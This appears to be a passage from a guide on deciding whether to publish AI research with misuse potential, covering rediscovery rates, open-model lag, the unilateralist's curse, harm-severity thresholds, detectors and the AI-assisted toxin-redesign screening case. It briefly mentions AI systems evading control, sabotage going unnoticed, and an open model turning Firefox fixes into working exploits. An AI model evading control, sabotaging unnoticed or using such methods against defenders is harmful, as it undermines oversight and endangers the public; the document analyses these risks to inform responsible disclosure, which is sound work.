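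*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues replicated OpenAI's GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen were students who had never worked on language models. The team adapted the code of Grover, a text generator from the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The computation would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google provided it free, and they noted that slower methods would have cost much less. On most tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

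The copy therefore came six months after the announcement, but a reviewer should not take that as the time another group would have needed to invent GPT-2, because the students had OpenAI's paper, which described what to build, and some of its smaller models. When deciding whether to release the weights along with the text, a reviewer should estimate how soon somebody would rebuild the withheld parts from the published ones. Deciding whether to release the text at all requires a different estimate, of how soon somebody would reach the result with no help from the paper.

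It is also a single case. Even if the true mean wait were two years, there would be a 23 per cent chance of a copy within six months. The Grover team's work also helped shorten the wait, but it was not published until May. An estimate made at the announcement in February would have had to allow for other people's future releases.

The students were not fraudsters, but once they put their weights online, anyone could use the model. People who cannot build a model themselves only have to wait until the most open of the capable groups publishes one.

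### How often people find the same software flaw

Computer security has better records. A government agency that discovers a flaw in a program can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying, and the choice depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure that likelihood.

The RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, from a private group that looks for them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders independently discovered fewer than 1 per cent of them within 90 days and 5.7 per cent within a year. Over the full 14 years of data, 40 per cent became public.

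Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software projects' records of reported flaws. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it, and found a rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent.

| Data | Flaws | Found again |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
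| RAND's private collection | more than 200 | 5.7% in a year |

Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the two studies to differences in data and method. Their data included flaws in Chrome and Android, which many people search, sometimes for a reward, so the easy flaws attract several reports. RAND's collection came from specialists, who may have kept flaws that others were unlikely to find. The studies also measured different events. RAND recorded when a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues counted second reports made before the maker published a fix, after which people have little reason to report the flaw again.

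Neither method detects the discoveries that matter most for misuse. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept (2017) that critics of government stockpiles worry about flaws that other states and criminals have found and kept secret, which RAND's data could not show. Herr and colleagues also expect their figure to be too low. Their data even miss the double discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that lay unnoticed for years until a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the engineer.

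The same authors had to correct their first version, published that July. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's records, but many of these marked repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automatic testing program. The correction lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. Someone counting concurrent AI papers can make the same mistake, since two papers that share an author or build on the same preprint are not independent discoveries.

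We can also use these records to check the assumption that the monthly chance is constant. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that RAND's flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, with a quarter lasting less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. If the chance were constant and the average the same, those cutoffs would be 2.0 and 9.6 years. The assumption fits the long-lived flaws almost exactly and somewhat underestimates early losses.

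Early rediscoveries are much more common in the records of Herr and colleagues. For Chrome, 6.9 per cent of flaws had a second report within a month and 10.2 per cent within a year. If the first month's rate had continued, the figure for the year would have been 58 per cent. Some of the drop in the rate comes from fixes, which end the counting, but we would also expect a drop if some flaws are easy and people find those quickly. Research results probably also vary in how easy they are to find, which is another reason to lengthen the estimate when months pass without a rival.

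These rates may not apply directly to AI papers. Shevlane and Dafoe think finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, which suggests longer waits for research. Severity may matter too. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people found its most severe flaws again 16.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.1 per cent for the next level down. If dangerous research results are also harder to reach, a field's average wait will underestimate how long others take to find them.

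Studies of simultaneous discovery seem to suggest that others would often find the same result soon. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person had rivals who stopped when they saw the result in print. This is a good reason to think that published records undercount rivals. But the list leaves out discoveries made only once, so we can't use it to estimate what share of discoveries someone else was about to make. Some of the listed pairs are also years apart, and a delay that long could matter to a fraud department preparing for a new kind of attack.

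### How far open models trail closed ones

Some papers describe an ability that comes mainly from a better general model. For these, the estimate should be the time until open models catch up with the best closed ones, as when DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open model on its combined index of benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test favoured open models, because they needed to beat the older closed model in only 5 per cent of resampled datasets to count as matching it. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

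Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on a forum, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside services that sometimes have faults, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

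The lag also depends on the skill. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber abilities. A reviewer can put such a figure into the formula without a monthly chance, because the delay is fairly steady. The figure doesn't apply to a new idea that no released model contains, because it measures how quickly developers catch up with systems whose abilities they can already see.

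### Are AI systems shortening the wait?

All the rediscovery rates above come from before 2018, when people did most of the searching. AI systems can now do some of it. Epoch reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public in the source code but had not yet reached users.

This is strong evidence about one of the two waits, the time needed to get from a published hint to a usable attack. The model started from a fix, which shows where the flaw is, so for software that wait may now be very short. A group that publishes a result but withholds its attack code should expect someone to rebuild the code sooner than in 2019.

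There is less evidence about independent discovery. Anthropic's model helped produce the attack on the HAWK signature scheme, which shows that a model can contribute to new results, but one case is weak evidence of how often two groups would now find the same result. Models could make such duplication more common, because groups that ask the same model about the same problem may get the same suggestion. No one seems to have measured how often this happens with current models.

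A group can test this on its own paper by giving a strong closed model the problem and a fixed budget, but none of the solution. If the model finds the result, anyone with access to such a model could do the same now. A misuser who needs an open model may have to wait for open models to catch up, perhaps four to seven months. Misusers also have to think of asking, so the estimate is more reliable for problems they already want solved. If the model fails, the wait is uncertain and the group has to rely on the other clues.

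### Should other groups' publications count?

Shevlane and Dafoe's rule for the whole field leaves out the chance that another research group will publish the same result, while someone weighing the marginal effect of one release would count it. Both approaches have problems in some cases.

Suppose five groups hold the voice-copying result, and misusers would need five years to find the method themselves if none of the groups published. Each group expects another to publish within two months, so it calculates that publishing now adds two months of harm, which at £3 million a year is £0.5 million. If each group values being first at £1 million, each will publish. Together they cause five years of harm, or £15 million, for a gain of £1 million. Each group calculated correctly, but it expected another to publish within two months only because the others were reasoning in the same way.

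The replication of GPT-2 nearly fits this pattern. Gokaslan and colleagues justified releasing their model partly on the grounds that many others could do the same. They also argued that such models were the best tool for countering machine-written text, a reason that doesn't depend on what others do. The first argument was probably true, but their own release ended the wait for a public replication.

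Suppose instead that one of the five groups has announced that it will publish everything next month, including the weights, and will not change its mind. If the other four hold back, they delay the harm by a month at most, which is worth £0.25 million. They also lose the chance to release a safer version first, with a detection tool and without the weights. They would therefore be wrong to withhold on the basis of the rule for the whole field, because the fifth group will not follow it.

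The two cases differ in whether the others' behavior still depends on what the field decides. This suggests that the reviewer should count papers that are already public, discoveries that misusers will make themselves or share with each other, and groups that would ignore any shared norm, but leave out groups that would hold back if others did. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This goes too far for work already in print, since no decision can withdraw it.

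The wait until others find the result never changes whether the estimate shows net harm or net benefit, so the dispute over it matters most when authors weigh net harm against other kinds of benefit. Authors have a conflict of interest in that decision. If a rival is two months behind, publishing gives society the knowledge only two months sooner, but the authors get all the credit for being first. The argument that others will publish soon makes the harm look small but doesn't reduce the authors' reward.

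Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a delay can make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences, even when another group will release the result eventually. A two-month delay is useful if banks need six weeks to update their checks, but does little if they need two years. Gokaslan, interviewed by Shevlane and Dafoe, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay in software security, which is often about one month. But a software maker can usually fix a flaw in weeks, and no comparable fix exists for people who trust a familiar voice.

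### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups hold the same result, any one of them can publish it without the others' consent. Each group estimates the effects of publication with some error, so the group that most underestimates the hazard is the one that publishes, even if all the groups are careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

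Suppose publishing would do £3 million of net harm, and each group's estimate is normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of £3 million. A single group has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication does good. The chance that at least one group makes this mistake is 58 per cent with five independent groups and 82 per cent with ten. If the five groups acted on the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 1 per cent.

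Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in the United States and France to keep quiet about the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because those neutrons might make a bomb possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published that spring, and the American groups then published too.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue for a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgement alone. The best remedy is to talk to the other groups and pool estimates. A group that cannot do so can reason that its choice matters only if all the others have held back, and ask what they may have seen. It can also require a larger estimated benefit before publishing. In the example above, that threshold would have to be about £2.5 million for each of the five groups to bring the overall chance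 of a mistake back down to 16 per cent.

Extra caution does harm when the result is beneficial. If publishing would do £3 million of good and all five groups had to agree, the chance that at least one would wrongly refuse is again 58 per cent. Conjecture's rule that every project member must consent can lead to the same kind of error. The figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. Groups that read the same papers and think in similar ways will tend to be wrong together, so each additional group with the result adds less danger, and pooling their judgments helps less.

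Learning that four other groups have the result shortens the expected wait until one of them publishes it, which makes publication look less harmful. But the unilateralist's curse is also a concern. If those groups have had the result for a year and none has published, they may have seen a hazard that the reviewer missed, or they may have found the result dull. The reviewer should ask them why they haven't published before treating their existence as a reason to go ahead.

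## Rating severity, breadth and reversibility

The estimates so far measure harm in pounds stolen, which are easy to add up. Other papers might help someone release a disease or publish a clinic's patient records, and a reviewer needs to compare such harms with fraud and with one another. That means asking how bad the harm is for each victim, how many people or systems it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it.

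The breadth of a harm is the number of people it affects, which is easy to confuse with the number of people the paper enables to cause it. In the earlier estimate, releasing the voice-copying paper in full enabled about 90 more fraudsters and gangs, who stole an additional £5 million a year. If the average victim loses £2,000, that is 2,500 victims a year. The 90 belong in the estimate of marginal uplift and the 2,500 are the breadth, so a reviewer who rated the breadth as high because "many more criminals could do this" would be counting the criminals twice. The two numbers can also be very different. A paper on a flaw in hospital software might enable only one skilled group, but a single attack by that group could affect the patients of hundreds of hospitals.

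### Thresholds in company frameworks and laws

Companies and legislators wrote most of the published scales for AI models, and most of these scales only set a threshold above which special duties begin. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same dollar figure but gave the number of people harmed only as "many individuals".

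OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document mentioned earlier. The risks it covers include contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, which can go beyond the law. However, the compliance document covers smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does.

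The lower figures match those in SB 53, a law that California enacted in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
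- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

California's definition also requires that the incident involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's figure covers only deaths, so an attack that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold for harm to people but not OpenAI's.

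Legislators changed the number of people during drafting; it was 100 in an earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill. New York's legislature also used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, though later amendments brought that law closer to California's.

California's definition excludes information from a model if people can already get it elsewhere in much the same form. A reviewer should count that availability in the baseline and keep it out of the severity rating, because a nerve agent kills as many people whether or not its recipe was already public.

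Other companies rely more on words to describe severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and compares the novel weapons it worries about to COVID-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates severe harm from harm that is "significant but not severe".

Outsiders find words like "severe" hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on such words with no measurable condition. The scoring involved judgement, and Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks. A numerical limit is still useful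 for papers, because if an organisation states what it will accept, others can see when it relaxes the standard.

### A severity score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used in computer security, covers ordinary harms as well as extreme ones. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system, which scores each software flaw from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The scorer records how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and how far an attack would expose data, alter it or make the system unavailable. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets a stranger on the internet take full control of a machine, without a password or any action by the victim, typically scores 9.8.

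The basic score measures the effect on an affected system, not how many systems are affected. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw, let attackers read secret data from hundreds of thousands of web servers. It scored 7.5 under version 3 and only 5.0 under version 2, because it exposed data without altering anything. The score also leaves out recovery. Version 4.0, from 2023, lets the scorer record whether a system recovers by itself, needs people to restore it or cannot recover, but this does not change the score.

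A reviewer of a paper about a software flaw can use the part of the flaw's severity score that covers damage, but must rate breadth and reversibility separately. The part that covers how easy the attack is belongs in the estimate of uplift.

The table rates four invented harms on these scales. The ratings depend only on the size of the harm, not on whether an AI model was involved.

| Harm | California's line | OpenAI's higher line | Anthropic's COVID-19 comparison | CVSS |
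|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud: £5 million a year, 2,500 victims | Below | Below | Below | No score, since there is no software flaw |
| Voice fraud: $3 billion a year, a million victims | Below, since there is no single incident | Below | Below | No score |
| One cyberattack on 400 hospitals: 60 deaths, $2 billion | Above | Below | Below | 9.8, if the flaw gives full control |
| Engineered epidemic: 10 million deaths | Above | Above | Comparable | No score |

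The larger fraud costs more money than the hospital attack but falls below every line, because it consists of a million small thefts.

### Steps of ten

A reviewer also needs to rate harms that fall between these lines or below all of them. An epidemic that kills ten million people is a million times as deadly as an attack that kills ten, but a five-point scale might rate the epidemic 5 and the attack 2, which makes the epidemic look two and a half times as bad.

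A scale avoids this if each level stands for ten times as much harm as the one below. The level is the base-10 logarithm of the number of people harmed, so ten deaths are level 1, a hundred are level 2 and ten million are level 7. California's line is at 1.7, and OpenAI's higher line is a little above 3. The scale also suits rough estimates, since a reviewer who cannot tell whether an attack would hurt 300 people or 3,000 is unsure by only one level.

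The level for breadth plus the level for the loss to each victim equals the level for the total loss. In the voice-copying case, 2,500 victims is level 3.4 and a loss of £2,000 each is level 3.3, so the total loss is level 6.7, or £5 million.

Reviewers should not average levels, however. If an attack is equally likely to kill ten people or ten million, the average level is 4, which stands for 10,000 deaths, but the average number of deaths is about five million.

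### A small chance of a very large harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a paper on a biological design model would add these chances of an attack before others found the result:

| Outcome | Added chance | Deaths | Average added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Large attack | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Global epidemic | 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
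| Total | | | 11.1 |

About 99 times out of 100, nothing happens, but the average is 11.1 deaths, and 90 per cent of that comes from the least likely outcome. A reviewer who rated only the typical bad case, ten deaths at a chance of 1 in 100, would miss almost all of the expected harm.

The average also depends mostly on the chance of an epidemic, which is the number the reviewer knows least about. The total falls to 2.1 deaths if that chance is ten times smaller and rises to 101 if it is ten times larger. The historical record is not much help in estimating it, because a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of not happening in fifty years.

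This kind of calculation can be abused, because anyone can make a paper look unpublishable by imagining a large enough disaster and giving it a small probability. Before a reviewer assigns a probability, someone should be able to describe, step by step, how the paper would lead to the disaster. The reviewer should also look for very large benefits. If the same paper would help vaccine developers enough to lower the chance of an epidemic by 2 in 1 million, publication would save lives on average. The reviewer should report the extreme case on its own line, with a range, so readers can see how much of the estimate depends on it.

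### Whether anyone can undo the harm

Harms of the same size can differ in how fully people can recover from them. A bank can refund a stolen £2,000, though the bank then bears the loss. A person whose voice criminals have copied can't replace it the way they could replace a leaked password.

Damage also has to be noticed before anyone can repair it. Anthropic writes that irreversible sabotage by AI systems would generally mean sabotage that goes unnoticed. Harm from a paper that shows how to tamper with medical records without leaving a trace would generally be irreversible for the same reason.

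Google considers how fast harm would occur and the prospects for recovery when deciding how much caution is justified. Defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are hard to build, so Google considers that leaking the weights of a model with dangerous abilities in these areas could be highly damaging. For large-scale manipulation, it argues that the slower pace of harm and the chance of defending society are reasons against security measures that would greatly reduce innovation. By the same reasoning, a reviewer has less reason to withhold a paper whose harm would build up over years, provided someone is watching for that harm and could respond.

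Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents, which is hard to do if the first accident is global or permanent. A reviewer can therefore accept a less certain estimate when the likely harm is recoverable, because a mistake would show up and others could correct it.

### Whether the group can undo the decision

A group that withholds a paper can still release it later, but it cannot withdraw a paper it has published. Wasil and colleagues argue that decisions made under deep uncertainty should account for this asymmetry.

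An example with invented figures shows how much waiting can be worth. Suppose a paper has a 60 per cent chance of doing £3 million of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing £4 million of harm. Publishing now is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4, or £0.2 million on average, so a group that had to decide today should publish. Suppose also that a six-month test would show which case is true, but the delay would reduce the good to £2.5 million. The group could then publish only if the test showed that the paper would do good, which is worth 0.6 × 2.5, or £1.5 million on average. The £1.3 million difference is the option value of waiting.

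The value of waiting depends on how much the group learns. If the test gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth £0.26 million, hardly more than publishing at once. If the group learns nothing during the delay, waiting is worse than publishing at once.

The value of waiting also depends on rivals. If there is an even chance that someone else will publish within a year, there is a 29 per cent chance that they will do so during the six months, and the group will no longer be able to decide whether the work becomes public. Assuming the paper does the same good or harm whoever publishes it, waiting for the perfect test is worth about £1.0 million.

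Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because a group can release the paper later but cannot go back and help the people who needed the result in the meantime. If a method for diagnosing a disease would save 100 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to 50 more deaths, which are as irreversible as any that misusers might cause. In January 2020, scientists posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus online, and Moderna and US government researchers settled the design of a vaccine within days. The sequence was a data hazard in Bostrom's sense, but withholding it for six months would have been a terrible mistake.

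Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that withholding research has drawbacks, because outside researchers cannot find flaws in work they have not seen and the benefits of AI may arrive later. They expect the slowdown to be small, and see some good in it because safety researchers would gain time. But their argument concerns progress towards very powerful AI, so it is not a reason to delay a paper on diagnosing disease.

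Each further delay can seem minor by itself, so a group may keep waiting long after it has stopped learning anything. When it decides to wait, it should write down what it expects to learn and the date on which it will publish unless it finds a reason not to.

### Harms that spread thinly

Fraud is the easiest diffuse harm to rate, because banks and police count it. The reviewer can record the yearly total instead of looking for a single incident, and should record the loss per victim beside it. The total is £50 million whether ten million people lose £5 each or 500 people lose £100,000 each, but the 500 may lose their homes.

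Loss of trust is harder to rate. If people can no longer rely on a familiar voice, everyone has to spend time on identity checks, including people no fraudster ever calls. One approach is to estimate what the checks cost. If 20 million bank customers each spent an extra minute a month proving who they are, that would take 4 million hours a year. At £10 an hour, it would cost £40 million, eight times the fraud in the voice-copying example. Most of this would happen without the paper, since voice-copying tools already exist, and nobody could say with much confidence what share the paper caused.

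The companies have not solved this problem either. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for its other legal risk categories, but says it is still at an early stage of doing this for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. It argues that measures like monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. Researchers cannot monitor how readers use a published paper, so they need some estimate of the harm before release, even a poor one.

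Faster competition between laboratories harms people mainly by making other harms more likely. Wasil and colleagues call it a structural risk factor. They imagine twenty laboratories all within three months of the leader. Each feels pressure to cut back on safety, and when one does, the pressure on the others grows. The researchers think OpenAI's release of GPT-3 probably sped up the spread of similar models, but they do not estimate by how much.

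A reviewer can measure, in months of progress, how much a paper on more efficient training might speed up the field. To explain what doubling the speed of AI progress would mean, Anthropic uses the example of training methods that become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a paper that makes training 20 per cent more efficient provides about two months of progress, because 1.2 is roughly 3 raised to the power of 2/12. This figure is an upper limit, since some laboratories will have found the improvement already, and it does not measure how much harm would follow.

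When a harm can't be estimated, the reviewer can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. If the voice-copying paper is released without the weights and with a detection tool, it prevents £0.5 million more fraud a year than it causes. Loss of trust would cancel that benefit if it cost each of the 20 million customers 2.5 pence a year, or if the paper were responsible for just over 1 per cent of the £40 million spent on checking. Either is quite possible, so the case for releasing even this safer version is weaker than it looks from the fraud figures alone.

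## Weighing countermeasures and the benefit to defenders

The safer version of the voice-copying paper reduces fraud only if banks use it to prevent £3 million of theft a year, and so far that figure is an assumption. Authors who want to publish have an incentive to overestimate it, so a reviewer should question it as closely as the estimate of harm.

### Five questions about the defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "offence-defence balance of knowledge" for whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Their points about defenders come down to five questions:

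1. **Would the defenders have known anyway?** If a system has many hidden weaknesses, news of one of them is valuable. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, a warning about it adds nothing.
2. **Can they use the result?** Defenders need people who can understand the paper, and the paper has to lead somebody to start work on a solution.
3. **Does a fix exist?** The weakness may lie in a detail that is easy to change or in the way the whole system works. Some attacks overwhelm any defence.
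4. **Can the fix spread?** The owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but new locks need action from everyone who owns a door.
5. **Who pays?** Shevlane and Dafoe treat cost as part of spreading a fix. It deserves its own question, because the people who would have to pay are often not the ones who would benefit.

Publishing a paper has close to zero benefit for defenders if they already knew the result, if they cannot use it, if no fix exists, or if the fix will not spread. Any one of these problems is enough, even if the other three are absent.

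### Software flaws, master keys and viruses

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Somebody else would probably have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reasonable argument for publishing flaws once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix than flaws in software. Many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use systems in which one master key opens every door. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary key to a single room. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key. Owners would have had to do this building by building, at their own expense, and give up the convenience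 of a master key. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the quarrel as a clash of cultures, since publishing a flaw in Blaze's field usually gets it repaired.

For some viruses, defenders may have no countermeasure to distribute. HIV still has no vaccine, and if a new virus were as hard to vaccinate against, a paper that helped people make it would do little for defenders. Nuclear research is the extreme example, because a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. The case for publishing a paper on a virus is stronger when doctors could develop a treatment in reasonable time.

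AI researchers have taken their ideas about disclosure mostly from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field, and its critics used arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe object that those arguments depend on easy and complete fixes, which AI researchers cannot take for granted.

### Why habits are harder to patch than software

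AI systems can take a person's place on the telephone, in email, on social media or at an online poker table, so the weakness a misuser exploits is often an ordinary social habit. In 2019 criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to get money out of a company. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit so useful that nobody wants to give it up. Warning the public also has drawbacks, because people who learn to doubt what they hear and read may come to doubt what is true.

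Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with misuse risks will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They base this on the properties of the two fields, not on a count of cases. They also expect the effect to vary between papers, and accept that many misuses will have an effective technical, institutional or behavioural countermeasure.

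A later case supports the worry about habits. Early in 2024, despite five years of warnings about fake voices, criminals stole about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup after an employee joined a video call with what looked and sounded like senior colleagues.

A bank can sometimes protect people without changing their habits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one bank used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is a company's account of a single success with its own product, and it doesn't specify whether the calls used a copied voice. Still, the money had to pass through the bank, which could check the transfer. A reviewer who finds that a paper's method exploits a habit should therefore look for an institution that could prevent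 the harm even if the habit persists.

### Detection as a countermeasure

Authors often respond to concerns about fake voices or text by offering a detector, and a model that generates fakes can help train one. Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties with this approach.

Misusers can test their fakes against a published detector. The Grover paper reports that after its detector removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of copied voices. A fraudster who has the detector can make 20 clips and use one that passes. If the clips are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. Giving the voice-copying paper's detector to banks would be better than putting it online.

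The detector may also be hard to use. Checking telephone calls may require surveillance and a lot of computation, and it produces false alarms. Suppose a bank takes a million calls a month, 100 of them with copied voices, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine calls. It would flag 90 fraudulent calls and 9,999 genuine ones. If the bank froze every flagged account, it would lock out so many honest customers that it would soon switch the detector off. If it only called the customers back, at £2 a call, it would spend about £20,000 a month to stop 90 thefts, worth £180,000 at £2,000 each. So the detector's value depends heavily on what the bank does after an alarm.

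Detectors of machine-written text have done badly. OpenAI released one in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

### The protein-design paper of 2025

Biologists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA for it from a specialist company, which checks the customer and runs software that compares the order with known toxins and viruses. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software did not detect them.

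They told two DNA companies and a few trusted contacts, some of them in the US government. Deciding whom else to tell was difficult. Jacob Beal, whose firm makes screening software, explains in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told, and that there was no reason to tell others.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Wittmann said on Microsoft's podcast that the major screening programs had a patch within a week or two. The group then widened the test from one toxin to 72 proteins to see whether the patches still worked. In about July 2024 it alerted DNA companies around the world through their industry consortium and pointed them to the updated software. It went public only after that,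 with a preprint that December and a paper in *Science* in October 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

Deciding what to print took a year and a half or more, far longer than the repair. Some advisers wanted full disclosure so that others could build defences, and others thought that nobody should ever share such information. The researchers judged the marginal uplift of each item by comparing it with what a misuser could already put together from public tools. That let them publish more than they had expected to. They held back the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the software had caught, and the code.

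When the reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the missing details, the authors arranged for a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to control access to them. Researchers apply with their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes secrecy terms. The material is tiered by hazard, and IBBIS can release it when the risk falls. The authors also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the system. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

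The fix was incomplete. According to press reports, the patched software still missed about 3 per cent of the most worrying designs. Those designs were likely to work according to computer predictions, but nobody had made the toxins to check. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the patched programs against a further attempt to disguise orders and found that the programs would probably still flag them. But they tested only designs that at least three of the four programs had caught before, so the result does not cover the designs that had escaped. They also warn that the programs will fail if AI tools learn to design working proteins that bear little resemblance to known ones. Screening that predicts what a protein does might catch these, but it is not yet ready for use.

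The five questions have unusually good answers here. The defenders were few, expert and already organised, and the fix was a software update. The misuse involved AI but had to go through a company that makes DNA, so the defence did not require the public to change its habits. However, the fix spread less completely than a browser update. The consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, but a company outside it may not screen orders at all.

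Most of the benefit to defenders also came before the public knew about the work. The DNA companies had their patches by the summer of 2024, so the patches didn't result from the 2025 publication. Publication could still help by informing companies outside the consortium and giving other researchers something to improve on. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that protein designers found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data.

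### Software flaws that Anthropic held back in 2026

The group had copied its approach from computer security, where it is customary for the person who finds a flaw to tell the maker privately and publish the details after a patch or a set period. This is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic now does this on a large scale with flaws that its models find. The roughly 50 organisations that got Claude Mythos Preview in April search their own software under Project Glasswing, while Anthropic searches open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. When Anthropic announced the project, it gave technical details only for flaws that had patches.

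The company follows the industry convention, which allows publication 90 days after a flaw is discovered or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. The deadline puts pressure on makers who might otherwise ignore a report. It also allows details to come out before a flaw is fixed, so the convention works well only if makers can fix flaws in time.

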